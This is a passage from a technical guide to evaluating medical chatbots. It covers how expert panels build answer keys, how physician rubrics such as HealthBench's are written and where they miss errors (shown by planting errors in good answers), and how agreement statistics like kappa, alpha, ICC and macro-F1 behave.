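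Krause and colleagues concluded that discussion gives a more rigorous standard than voting. Their figures are consistent with that but can't establish it, because the three specialists who voted also wrote the final key through discussion, so discussion was bound to score 100%. The specialists discussed only the images on which they had differed, so a lesion that all three overlooked stayed out of the key and never counted as a miss. Their majority vote caught 88.1% of the diseased images, close to the 87% or so expected if they had erred independently. Because the study couldn't detect an error that all three made, this match, though suggestive, doesn't establish that they shared no errors.

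Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, avoided part of this problem by using two separate panels. Six radiologists, three on each panel, read each of 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals. Within each panel, the radiologists read alone and then had up to two rounds of anonymous written discussion online, a procedure close to Delphi. The researchers measured agreement between the two panels with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They also tried counting a finding as present if any one of the three radiologists reported it.

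| Finding | Two single readers | Two majority votes | Any reader says yes | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The best rule for resolving disagreements depended on the finding. Radiologists who had missed a fracture usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out, so counting a fracture as present if any one radiologist reported it worked as well as discussion and took less time. That rule didn't help with cloudy areas, because the radiologists could all see them but disagreed about what they were. Discussion helped most with fluid in the lungs, where the radiologists had to decide how much counted. It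 slightly reduced agreement on nodules, because one panel became more inclined to answer "possibly".

Discussion also had mixed results in individual cases. In one, a radiologist in the minority measured the heart against the width of the chest and persuaded the other two that it was enlarged. In another, both panels discussed the same possible collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions.

When doctors grade written advice, one of them may notice that the user mentioned a medicine that makes bleeding dangerous. The others will probably accept the point once they hear it, so the panel shouldn't settle the grade by a vote that ignores it. If the doctors disagree about how likely a heart problem must be to justify an emergency visit, they should agree on a threshold before labelling anything, or accept that they are voting on a value judgement.

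These agreement figures don't show that the panels were right, because two panels can overlook the same fracture. Huh and colleagues could check answers against pathology. In their study, two radiologists at one hospital and three at another met to agree on their answers. The pair caught 62.2% of the cancers and the trio 60.4%, both fewer than the seven-member vote. This is weak evidence against discussion, since there was only one group of each size, with different people in each, but it does show that a group can agree fully and still miss more than a third of the cancers.

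### Weighting experts by their error rates

A simple vote gives a careful expert and a careless one the same weight. The obvious remedy is to weight the experts by accuracy, but measuring accuracy seems to require the very answers that the evaluator lacks. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for doctors who had recorded the same patients' details differently. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the experts:

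1. Guess the labels. If two of three doctors call a case urgent, start by treating it as urgent with a probability of two-thirds.
2. Estimate each expert's error rates. Treating those guesses as correct for now, count how often each doctor says "urgent" when the case probably is urgent, and how often when it probably isn't. Count how common urgent cases are as well.
3. Reweight. Recalculate the probability that each case is urgent, taking each doctor's error rates into account.
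4. Repeat the second and third steps until the probabilities stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. For case $i$ and possible label $k$,

$$P(\text{true label of } i \text{ is } k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of all cases with label $k$, $y_{ij}$ is the label that expert $j$ gave to the case, and $\theta_{j,k,y}$ is the probability that expert $j$ answers $y$ when the truth is $k$.

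Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give an example in which this overturns a majority. In terms of urgency, suppose 20% of cases are urgent. Doctor A says "urgent" for 75% of the urgent cases but also for 40% of the others. For doctor B the figures are 65% and 30%, and for doctor C they are 90% and 20%. On one case, A and B say "urgent" and C says "not urgent". The two possibilities have these weights:

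$$\text{urgent: } 0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.10 = 0.00975$$

$$\text{not urgent: } 0.8 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.80 = 0.0768$$

Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.11 that the case is urgent, even though two of the three doctors said it was. The probability is low because A and B often raise false alarms, C seldom misses an urgent case, and most cases aren't urgent.

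Because the algorithm estimates separate error rates for each true label, it can also use a biased expert's judgments. If a doctor sends almost everyone to hospital, that advice is weak evidence that a patient needs to go, but the doctor's rare advice to stay home is strong evidence that a patient can.

The calculation assumes that, for any given true label, experts make their errors independently. If A and B trained at the same hospital and learned the same mistaken rule, the algorithm treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and may underrate the doctor who was right. The algorithm also needs many cases per expert. Even when the answers are known, getting 80 out of 100 cases right leaves a doctor's accuracy uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction.

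In the lung cancer study, Huh and colleagues fitted a latent class model, from the same statistical family, to all ten radiologists' readings. It gave the best result of any method of combining the readings, with no false alarms, but detected only 72.6% of the cancers.

An error rate makes sense only if there is a true label, which a judgment question may not have. If four of the ten doctors consistently prefer the emergency department because they place more weight on rare disasters, the algorithm will treat their preference as inaccuracy and discount it.

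### When the minority may know something

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can choose a minority answer even when the evaluator has only one question and no record of the experts' accuracy. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which the paper calls the *surprisingly popular* answer.

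They illustrate it by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and realise that most people don't. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. People who know these figures, but not which situation they are in, will predict a share of yes votes between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, lower than predicted, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

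Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and skin lesions. For the lesion questions, dermatologists judged whether the lesions in 80 images were benign or malignant. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge.

The art prices show why a majority vote of competent people can be less accurate than a typical voter. When a work was worth $100,000, a typical art professional had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each professional leaned toward a low price because they knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. The same could happen with doctors who all know that most chest tightness is harmless.

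Suppose the ten doctors predicted, on average, that 85% of their colleagues would answer "today". Only 60% did, so the rule would select "emergency department now". The four doctors in the minority may have recognised a pattern that the others missed, or they may just be more cautious and unaware of how many colleagues share their caution. In the second case, the result reflects a misjudgment about other doctors and gives no information about the user's heart. Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule finds the best answer given the respondents' evidence, and their guarantee assumes ideal respondents. The rule is also crude on a typical panel of three, where a single vote changes an answer's share by 33 percentage points. For a small panel, its best use may be to pick out cases for discussion.

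### How the choice of key changes the result

An imperfect answer key changes the scores of everything graded against it, sometimes raising them and sometimes lowering them. Huh and colleagues used their panels to grade ten other radiologists and a commercial AI system on the same 100 X-rays. Judged against pathology, the AI caught 82.6% of the cancers and raised no false alarms. When the seven-member vote was the key, the AI appeared to catch 94.6% and to raise false alarms on 14.5% of the X-rays that the panel considered healthy. Those false alarms were cancers that the AI had found and the panel had missed. Where both had missed a cancer, the AI was marked correct.

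The ten radiologists appeared to improve even more, from catching 66.4% of the cancers to 83.8%, because they tended to miss the same tumours as the panel. The AI system's lead over them in overall accuracy shrank from about 11 percentage points to two. Giving the radiologists the AI system's output also appeared to help less. It raised the share of cancers they caught by 6.4 points according to pathology, but by 2.8 points according to the vote.

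In the simulation in *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels*, by contrast, a panel's key usually made a good test look worse at catching disease. The simulated test made its mistakes independently of the panel, so when the panel was wrong, the test tended to lose credit for being right. The radiologists made many of the same mistakes as the panel and gained credit for them. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether a chatbot's score is too high or too low without knowing how far the chatbot shares its panel's errors.

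*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) describes an apparent benefit of AI that depended on the choice of answer key. The researchers asked 51 Hungarian high-school students without medical training to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did this once alone and once with an AI classifier, four weeks apart. The researchers had selected the images so that the classifier was right on only 35 of them, according to the labels in the public collection the X-rays came from. By those labels, the students' accuracy was 60.4% alone and 65.3% with the classifier (p = 0.002).

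A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the X-rays without seeing the original labels. They placed 23 of the 50 in an indeterminate grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without the classifier's help and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178). Counting all 23 indeterminate knees as healthy, or all as diseased, did not restore the benefit.

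The larger gain had come mostly from the doubtful images. On those, seeing the classifier's answer raised the students' scores by 7.7 points under the original labels, compared with 2.5 points on the rest. The classifier had learned from labels in the same public collection, and on knees that the panel couldn't classify, its answers moved students toward the collection's labels. An evaluator who forces every case into "yes" or "no" would miss this. Only 5% of the 318 diagnostic studies collected the information needed to detect it, which is the experts' remaining uncertainty about each patient.

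The classifier may still have helped, since two secondary analyses found a small benefit on the 27 clear images. The new panel was also not clearly better than the old labels. Its members' independent grades agreed only slightly (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance), and after discussion they sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical sets of independent ratings. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that the conclusion differed between the two expert keys. A side result also changed with the key. More extraverted students were less accurate under the original labels, but under the panel's labels this association disappeared and the estimate changed sign.

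Before publishing a score, evaluators can check for this kind of instability by having a second panel label some of the cases. *Eustachian tube dysfunction* divided its patients between two panels of three but assigned 20 to both. For a chatbot test, evaluators could grade the same replies against each panel's answer key and report both scores.

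## Writing a physician rubric and testing it for gaps

The chosen panel can write a rubric, but a reply may still go wrong in a way that no criterion covers. HealthBench is the best-studied example, because researchers have copied its design and measured what its criteria miss.

### HealthBench and its variants

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians from 26 specialties and 60 countries produced them. Each rubric criterion is worth a nonzero whole number of points from −10 to +10. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total, according to *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a similar benchmark for law and finance.

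Physicians wrote most of these criteria, each for a single conversation. The exceptions are 34 *consensus criteria*, which the developers wrote in advance and attached to a conversation only if at least two-thirds of the clinicians asked agreed they were relevant. These make up about 14% of the criteria in the rubrics. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public implementation of the test, also breaks the criteria down by subject. Completeness accounts for 39%, accuracy for 33%, and awareness of context for 16%, with the rest divided between communication and following instructions. The chest-tightness message could belong to either the 482 conversations about recognising emergencies or the 594 about noticing missing information.

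Evaluators also use smaller versions of HealthBench. HealthBench Hard keeps 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus keeps 3,671 and grades them only on the consensus criteria. HealthBench Professional, a separate set from 2026, has 525 tasks written by physicians, such as drafting a clinical note or finding evidence on a treatment. Its rubrics have about two criteria per task, compared with 11 in HealthBench. According to *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026), HealthBench Professional also adjusts its score for the length of the reply.

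In the original study, physicians who wrote replies without AI scored only 0.13 out of 1, while those who could consult the April 2025 models scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone (0.49). Length may explain this gap, because a reply of three correct sentences may be good advice but will miss most of the criteria on completeness.

Scores also depend on the grader. OpenAI's paper reported a score of 0.60 for o3, but Inspect Evals obtained 0.51 with a cheaper model grader and a sample of 250 conversations. In the same December 2025 tests, GPT-5.1 scored 0.50 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.44. On HealthBench Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.24 in February 2026. Developers have since replaced all these models.

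### Scoring a reply to the chest-tightness message

The ten doctors might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to have a clinician assess them today | +10 |
| Asks what time the tightness ended | +5 |
| Tells the user to call an ambulance if the tightness returns | +3 |
| States that stress caused the tightness | −8 |

The grader adds up the points for every criterion that the reply meets, then divides by the most that a reply could earn:

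$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator for this rubric is $10 + 5 + 3 = 18$.

Suppose the chatbot replies that the tightness was only stress, but that the user should see a doctor today to be safe and call an ambulance if it comes back. This reply meets the first, third and last criteria:

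$$\frac{10 + 3 - 8}{18} = 0.28$$

Another reply asks when the tightness ended and mentions the ambulance, but tells the user that seeing a doctor can wait until Monday. It scores $(5+3)/18 = 0.44$. The doctors probably didn't mean to rank the replies that way, but a reply gets zero on the first criterion whether it fails to recommend seeing a doctor today or advises against it. A fifth criterion, deducting ten points for telling the user to wait, would lower the second reply's score to −0.11.

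Benchmarks treat negative scores differently. HealthBench includes them in the average, then limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) raises each negative score to zero before averaging. Under the four-criterion rubric, a reply that says only that stress was the cause scores $-8/18 = -0.44$. If the chatbot also gives one perfect reply, its average is 0.28 by HealthBench's method and 0.50 by LiveMedBench's. Under LiveMedBench's rule, further dangerous advice does not lower the score of a reply that has already fallen to zero.

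### What makes a criterion usable

For PRBench, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria, following rules that apply equally well to medicine. Each criterion has to be correct, cover only one point, and contain everything the grader needs. Most readers should agree on whether a reply meets it. The criteria shouldn't overlap, or a model could lose points twice for one mistake. Together, they should cover everything in a perfect reply.

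Suppose one of the doctors proposes the criterion "gives appropriate advice about urgency and explains the warning signs". A grader wouldn't know how to score a reply that does only one of these. The word "appropriate" also leaves the medical judgment to the grader, and the criterion doesn't specify which warning signs count. A better version would be "tells the user to go to hospital as an emergency if the tightness ended less than 12 hours ago". It has one requirement with an explicit threshold, taken from the NICE guideline, and a grader can check it without knowing any cardiology.

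Farrow and colleagues measured how much this kind of detail matters. They took 490 medical questions from a collection called MedHallu, each with one correct and one false answer, and scored both answers with rubrics of three kinds. One rubric asked the same general questions about every answer, such as whether it was factually correct. Another kind was written for each question but stayed fairly general. The most detailed kind named the expected facts, for example that type 1 diabetes results from an immune attack on the cells that make insulin. The researchers summarised the results with a measure that counts each tie as half a success:

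$$\text{discrimination} = \text{share of pairs where the correct answer scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share of ties}$$

A rubric scores 1 for discrimination if it always ranks the correct answer higher, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. The general rubric's score depended heavily on which model did the grading, because the grader had to supply the medical knowledge. The differences between graders shrank as the rubrics became more detailed. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria from the most detailed rubrics, discrimination on the hardest questions fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. These rubrics had an unusual advantage because the model that wrote them could read the source of the correct answer.

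PRBench also has rules for the weights: an author first picks one of six levels of importance, then a number within that level. Something essential gets 8 to 10 points, something important 4 to 7, and a useful extra 1 to 3, with matching negative levels for faults. On this scale, the −8 for blaming stress marks a fault severe enough to invalidate the whole reply. Yet a reply that blames stress but meets all three positive criteria still scores $10/18 = 0.56$. The labels help authors choose consistent numbers, but they don't ensure that the total score matches what the labels mean.

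In 2025, the best models scored 0.51 on PRBench's finance questions and 0.50 on its legal ones, and no more than 0.39 on the hardest questions in either field. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 now leads the legal leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* with 61.6%. But GPT-6 Astra scores 48.4%, about the same as GPT-5, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 47.6%, below the older Claude Opus 4.6 at 52.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 is probably not much worse at law than its predecessor, since it leads the GDPval-AA comparisons of professional work. It may leave out details that the legal rubrics give points for, or make good points that no criterion covers, but the total score doesn't show which.

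Before releasing PRBench, its developers asked independent experts whether each criterion was valid, and the experts agreed on 93.9% of them. This kind of review can identify bad criteria but doesn't reliably reveal missing ones, because reviewers are judging the criteria they are given.

### Guidelines or physicians' opinions

Mutisya and colleagues (2025) argued that rubrics like HealthBench's should rest on versioned clinical guidelines, whose exact edition is on record, rather than physicians' opinions. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a benchmark that generates its rubrics from guidelines, makes a similar argument. HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted the points without recording why some mattered more than others, so a reader can't tell whether a high-scoring answer follows the best evidence or one doctor's habits.

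*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) attaches a record to every criterion that makes a medical claim. Where applicable, the record includes the organisation behind the guideline, the edition, the exact passage, the patients it covers, any threshold, and the region where it applies. For the 12-hour criterion, the record would cite the passage in NICE's guideline and state that it was written for clinicians in England. If NICE changed the threshold, the evaluator could find every criterion that depended on it. Without such records, a rubric based on the Dutch phone protocol for chest pain could have kept the old rules after the protocol changed in October 2024.

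The best argument for keeping physicians involved is that guidelines don't cover everything a good reply should do. If an evaluator allowed only guideline-based criteria, replies would earn nothing for handling the rest well. In the chest-tightness case, NICE didn't write its guideline to settle whether a chatbot should ask a question before giving advice, or how to avoid frightening someone who feels fine. Even if every criterion had a source in a guideline, someone would still have to set the weights, for example by deciding that asking about the time is worth five points and mentioning the ambulance three.

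Guidelines also rest partly on opinion. The benchmark with the detailed records ranks its sources in three tiers, and the second tier is professional consensus statements. Sometimes physicians' opinions in a rubric are even turned into guidelines. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* describes a system that checks medical advice against "guidelines" its developers extracted from HealthBench's rubrics. They relied on HealthBench for the correctness of those rules.

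Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, consider both kinds of source inadequate. They argue that guidelines summarise evidence coarsely and often hide how uncertain it is and how much patients differ, so researchers should make far more use of patients' outcomes after treatment. Where nobody has collected these outcomes, a sensible rubric would cite a guideline for each criterion that has one and mark the rest as opinion. The evaluator could then report a separate score for each group of criteria.

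LiveMedBench combines the two sources differently. Every week, its software collects patients' questions and verified physicians' replies from four online medical communities. One language model extracts the physician's advice, and another compares each piece of it with guidelines and published research. If the evidence contradicts any of the advice, the software discards the whole case. Advice that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts can stay, as long as some of the rest has support. A model then turns the remaining advice into a rubric of about six criteria per case. When two physicians reviewed 292 of these criteria, one approved 96% and the other 91%.

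This method is cheap and keeps the questions current, but the rubric can contain only what a physician wrote in a forum post. A chatbot that gives different, equally good advice gets no credit. That may partly explain the low scores. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored only 39.2% in February 2026. Yan and colleagues also found that 32 of 38 models did worse on cases posted after their training data ended. They suspect that models had seen some of the older cases during training and that medical knowledge had changed since then, though the newer cases may also have been harder.

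### Planting errors in good answers

To find out what rubrics miss, Farrow and colleagues put a known error into an answer and checked whether its score fell. They worked with 500 HealthBench conversations, all of HealthBench Professional and 585 LiveMedBench cases, and followed the same procedure each time:

1. OpenAI's o3 answered the question.
2. Two other models decided which of 13 types of error could fit into the answer. A dosage error, for instance, needs an answer that mentions a dose. The researchers used a type only if both models agreed.
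3. Another model planted one error of that type and left the rest of the answer as it was. It worked without reference to the rubric.
4. A program checked that the edit was small. A separate model checked that the error was present, that it could plausibly affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read smoothly. An edit that failed got one more attempt before the researchers discarded it.
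5. The benchmark's usual grader scored the original and altered answers separately, using the benchmark's own rubric.

The result was 6,344 pairs of answers. To find out whether the errors mattered, the researchers showed 117 HealthBench pairs to 12 reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist). Two reviewers looked at each pair and said whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They said yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. In one pair, the original reply suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child's ear infection pain, and the altered version suggested aspirin. Both reviewers said this could change the child's treatment, and one explained that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness, in children.

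The two reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs. Most of their disagreements were about errors that don't directly contradict the correct advice. For example, an answer about hair transplants was changed to cite an invented study for a statistic that was already right. One reviewer thought the false citation might persuade a patient to have the operation, while the other thought it wouldn't change the patient's care.

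On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie, in which the planted error left the score unchanged:

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

HealthBench did best, but its discrimination of 0.599 is much closer to the 0.5 expected by chance than to 1. Two other graders that the researchers tried on a similar set of HealthBench pairs did only slightly better.

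These figures don't show that HealthBench overlooks 58% of the mistakes chatbots make. The researchers made small changes to otherwise unaltered answers, whereas a chatbot's natural errors may be larger or come several at a time. Also, no one had confirmed that the original answers were free of errors.

When a rubric is used to compare models over thousands of replies, missing one error matters little if errors of that type usually lower the score, because the losses add up. But some types of error leave the average unchanged. On HealthBench Professional, planting a dosage error raised the score in 3.6% of pairs and lowered it in another 3.6%. A model that often got doses wrong could therefore score as well as one that got them right, however many questions the evaluator asked.

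### Which errors leave the score unchanged

The 13 types of error differed widely. In this table, a criterion is relevant if it was written for that particular conversation and concerns the content the error changed. A majority vote of three language models determined which criteria were relevant.

| Planted error | Reviews saying it could change care | Altered answers with no relevant criterion | Discrimination on HealthBench |
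|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: advises waiting when the patient needs care | 100% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Treatment error: recommends a treatment that the evidence contradicts | 94% | 45% | 0.77 |
| Missed contraindication: recommends a drug that is unsafe for this patient | 94% | 47% | 0.76 |
| Over-triage: sends the patient for urgent care without need | 72% | 47% | 0.68 |
| Omission: leaves out a critical step | 94% | 35% | 0.62 |
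| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 0.59 |
| Overgeneralisation: applies a finding to too many people | 67% | 64% | 0.55 |
| Dosage error | 100% | 72% | 0.54 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 79% | 0.54 |
| Additional diagnosis: adds one without support | 72% | 80% | 0.52 |
| Threshold error: gives the wrong cut-off for acting | 100% | 88% | 0.52 |
| Evidence fabrication: cites an invented study or guideline | 50% | 95% | 0.52 |
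| Failure to seek information | 56% | 33% | 0.34 |

The last row is based on only six pairs, so its discrimination figure means little, and each percentage in the first column of figures comes from only 18 reviews. Still, the rubric detected dosage or threshold errors barely more often than chance, even though reviewers judged every time that the error could change the patient's care.

Suppose a good reply under the chest-tightness rubric tells the user to see a doctor today, or to go to hospital as an emergency if the tightness ended less than 12 hours ago. If an under-triage error changes "today" to "Monday", the reply loses the ten points for same-day assessment, because the doctors knew urgency would matter and wrote a criterion for it. If a threshold error changes "12 hours" to "2 hours", the score stays the same because none of the four criteria covers that threshold, even though someone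 whose tightness ended six hours ago would then stay away from the emergency department.

The doctors could add a criterion for the 12-hour limit, but another reply might misstate an aspirin dose or the blood pressure at which to call for help. They can't list every number that a chatbot might get wrong. Additions are even harder to predict, because there is no limit to the studies and diagnoses a chatbot can make up.

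A relevant criterion also doesn't always detect the error. Individually, the relevant criteria had a discrimination of only 0.61. One reason is that a criterion can concern the right subject but check the wrong detail. "Recommends ibuprofen for the pain" is relevant to an error in the ibuprofen dose, but a reply that recommends ten times the correct dose still meets it.

Making a rubric longer doesn't necessarily make it better. HealthBench conversations with more criteria produced fewer ties, but the extra differences were often in the wrong direction, and overall discrimination didn't reliably improve. When the scores differed, the original answer won 88% of the time with rubrics of two to six criteria, but 68% of the time with the longest rubrics, which had 16 to 31. Each extra criterion gives the grader another chance to change its decision for reasons unrelated to the error.

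Errors may also become harder to detect as models improve. When the researchers planted errors in answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker model than o3, discrimination was 0.66, compared with 0.61 for o3 under the same conditions. Longer answers explained only part of the difference.

### What targeted criteria and fact-checking recover

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they replaced the usual rubric with one criterion for each of the 13 types of error, each deducting seven points. With this rubric, the grader detected 91% of the fabricated evidence, 86% of the over-triage and 62% of the treatment errors. It detected far fewer of the dosage errors (31%) and threshold errors (17%), because prompting the grader to check for a wrong dose doesn't give it the right one. It detected only 2% of the omissions.

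Even the 91% is misleading, because the grader mostly flagged citations of any kind. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 of the altered answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader still flagged 29 of the answers for fabrication. Its stated reason was sometimes that a study dated 2026 must be fictional because 2026 was in the future. With older real studies, it made the same mistake in eight out of ten answers. An evaluator who used this criterion would therefore penalise chatbots for citing genuine research.

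The other remedy was *retrieval*, in which the grader looks up evidence instead of relying on what it already knows. The researchers had a model break each answer into about 32 claims, search the web for each, and decide whether the results supported it. They tested 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both answers the same score. They left out errors that only remove text, since a missing claim can't be looked up. The model picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of the altered answers, and in 87.5% of those cases it found the claim unsupported. It therefore flagged about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed, including most of the dosage errors and all of the fabricated evidence.

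But when the researchers ran the same check on the original answers, it also flagged 55.3% of them. Some of those flags may have been right, because o3 makes mistakes too, but nobody checked. Until someone does, retrieval is more useful for choosing which claims a doctor should review than for deducting points automatically. Searching a curated medical library instead of the open web might reduce false alarms, but the researchers couldn't afford to test this.

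The basic error-planting test is much cheaper. Farrow and colleagues spent $1,136 on model fees for all three benchmarks, including $99 on HealthBench Professional. An evaluator with a new rubric could plant errors in a few dozen good answers, see which types of error leave the score unchanged, and either write criteria for them or publish a list of them with the score. For the chest-tightness rubric, that list would include wrong time limits.

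## Measuring agreement and the score it allows

Two doctors who apply the chest-tightness rubric to the same replies will disagree on some decisions. An evaluator needs to know how often, because disagreement among experts limits the score that even another expert could expect against their key. Researchers measure agreement with several statistics, and the same decisions can show high agreement by one and low agreement by another.

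### Raw agreement and kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two doctors check 200 replies against the criterion "tells the user to have a clinician assess them today". Each decides that half of the replies meet it, and they agree on 170, or 85%. Two people tossing coins would agree on about 100, so some of the 85% is due to chance.

*Kappa* corrects for that luck:

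$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. $P_e$ is the product of the two doctors' shares of "met" decisions plus the product of their shares of "not met" decisions. If each doctor marks half the replies "met", $P_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and kappa is $(0.85 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.70$.

Now suppose the chatbot improves, so that each doctor judges that 90% of its replies meet the criterion. The doctors still agree on 85% of all replies, but chance agreement rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so kappa falls to $(0.85 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.17$.

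| Decisions on 200 replies | Half pass | 90% pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors say "met" | 85 | 165 |
| Only the first doctor says "met" | 15 | 15 |
| Only the second doctor says "met" | 15 | 15 |
| Both doctors say "not met" | 85 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

In the 90% column, the first doctor marked 20 replies "not met", and the second doctor agreed on only five of them. If the evaluator wants to find the replies that leave out the advice, the low kappa indicates that these doctors can't do it consistently. The disagreement matters much less if the evaluator only wants the chatbot's pass rate, which both doctors put at 90%.

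This *base-rate problem* also occurs in real data. In *Towards a New Standard* (2025), two pathologists made 146 paired readings of breast tissue with a new kind of microscope. They disagreed in four readings about whether a tumour was present, and kappa was 0.94. They disagreed in only two about whether the specimen was suitable, yet kappa was 0.65. Those figures imply that they called nearly every specimen suitable, so chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement on suitability.

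As chatbots improve and more replies meet each criterion, kappa can fall even if the doctors grade as carefully as before. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw agreement and the pass rate alongside kappa.

### Statistics for larger panels and other scales

Cohen's kappa, the version above, requires two raters who have both judged every item. With three or more raters, even raw agreement can mean two things: how often all of them agree, or how often a pair agrees on average. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm* (2021), three pathologists sorted 199 lung tumours by the share of cells that carried a particular protein. All three agreed on 62% of the tumours, while pairs agreed 75% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the chance correction to more than two raters, was 0.61.

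*Krippendorff's alpha* also works when each rater has judged only some of the items. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For unordered categories, disagreement is the share of mismatched pairs, and alpha can be interpreted much like kappa. For ordered categories, the evaluator can make large differences count for more. For example, a doctor who answers "emergency department now" can be counted as disagreeing less with one who answers "today" than with one who answers "stay at home".

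The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) suits numerical ratings, such as a mark from 1 to 5 for empathy. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The middle term in the denominator covers differences in how strict the raters are in general, and the last term covers everything else. An evaluator who only needs to rank the replies can use a version of the ICC that leaves out the middle term. The ICC has its own form of the base-rate problem. Doctors whose marks are accurate to within half a point will have a high ICC on replies that range from terrible to excellent, and a low one on replies of similar quality.

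*Macro-F1* compares a set of decisions with a key, and evaluators often use it to check a model grader against doctors. For the "met" decisions,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the replies that both the grader and the key mark "met", $FP$ those that only the grader does, and $FN$ those that only the key does. The evaluator repeats the calculation for "not met" and averages the two results. With the first doctor as the key in the 90% example, the second doctor's F1 is 0.92 for "met" but 0.25 for "not met", so macro-F1 is 0.58. A grader that marked every reply "met" would match 90% of the first doctor's decisions, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.47.

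If both raters pass the same share of replies, macro-F1 equals $(1 + \kappa)/2$. A macro-F1 of 0.58 therefore represents the same weak agreement as a kappa of 0.17, although it looks much better.

| Statistic | Suitable data | Value at chance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any categories, reported with the pass rate | Depends on the pass rate |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters who judged every item | 0 |
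| Krippendorff's alpha | Larger panels, missing ratings or ordered categories | 0 |
| ICC | Numerical ratings | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | Met-or-not decisions compared with a key | 0.5, if the grader and the key pass the same share |

### How well doctors agree

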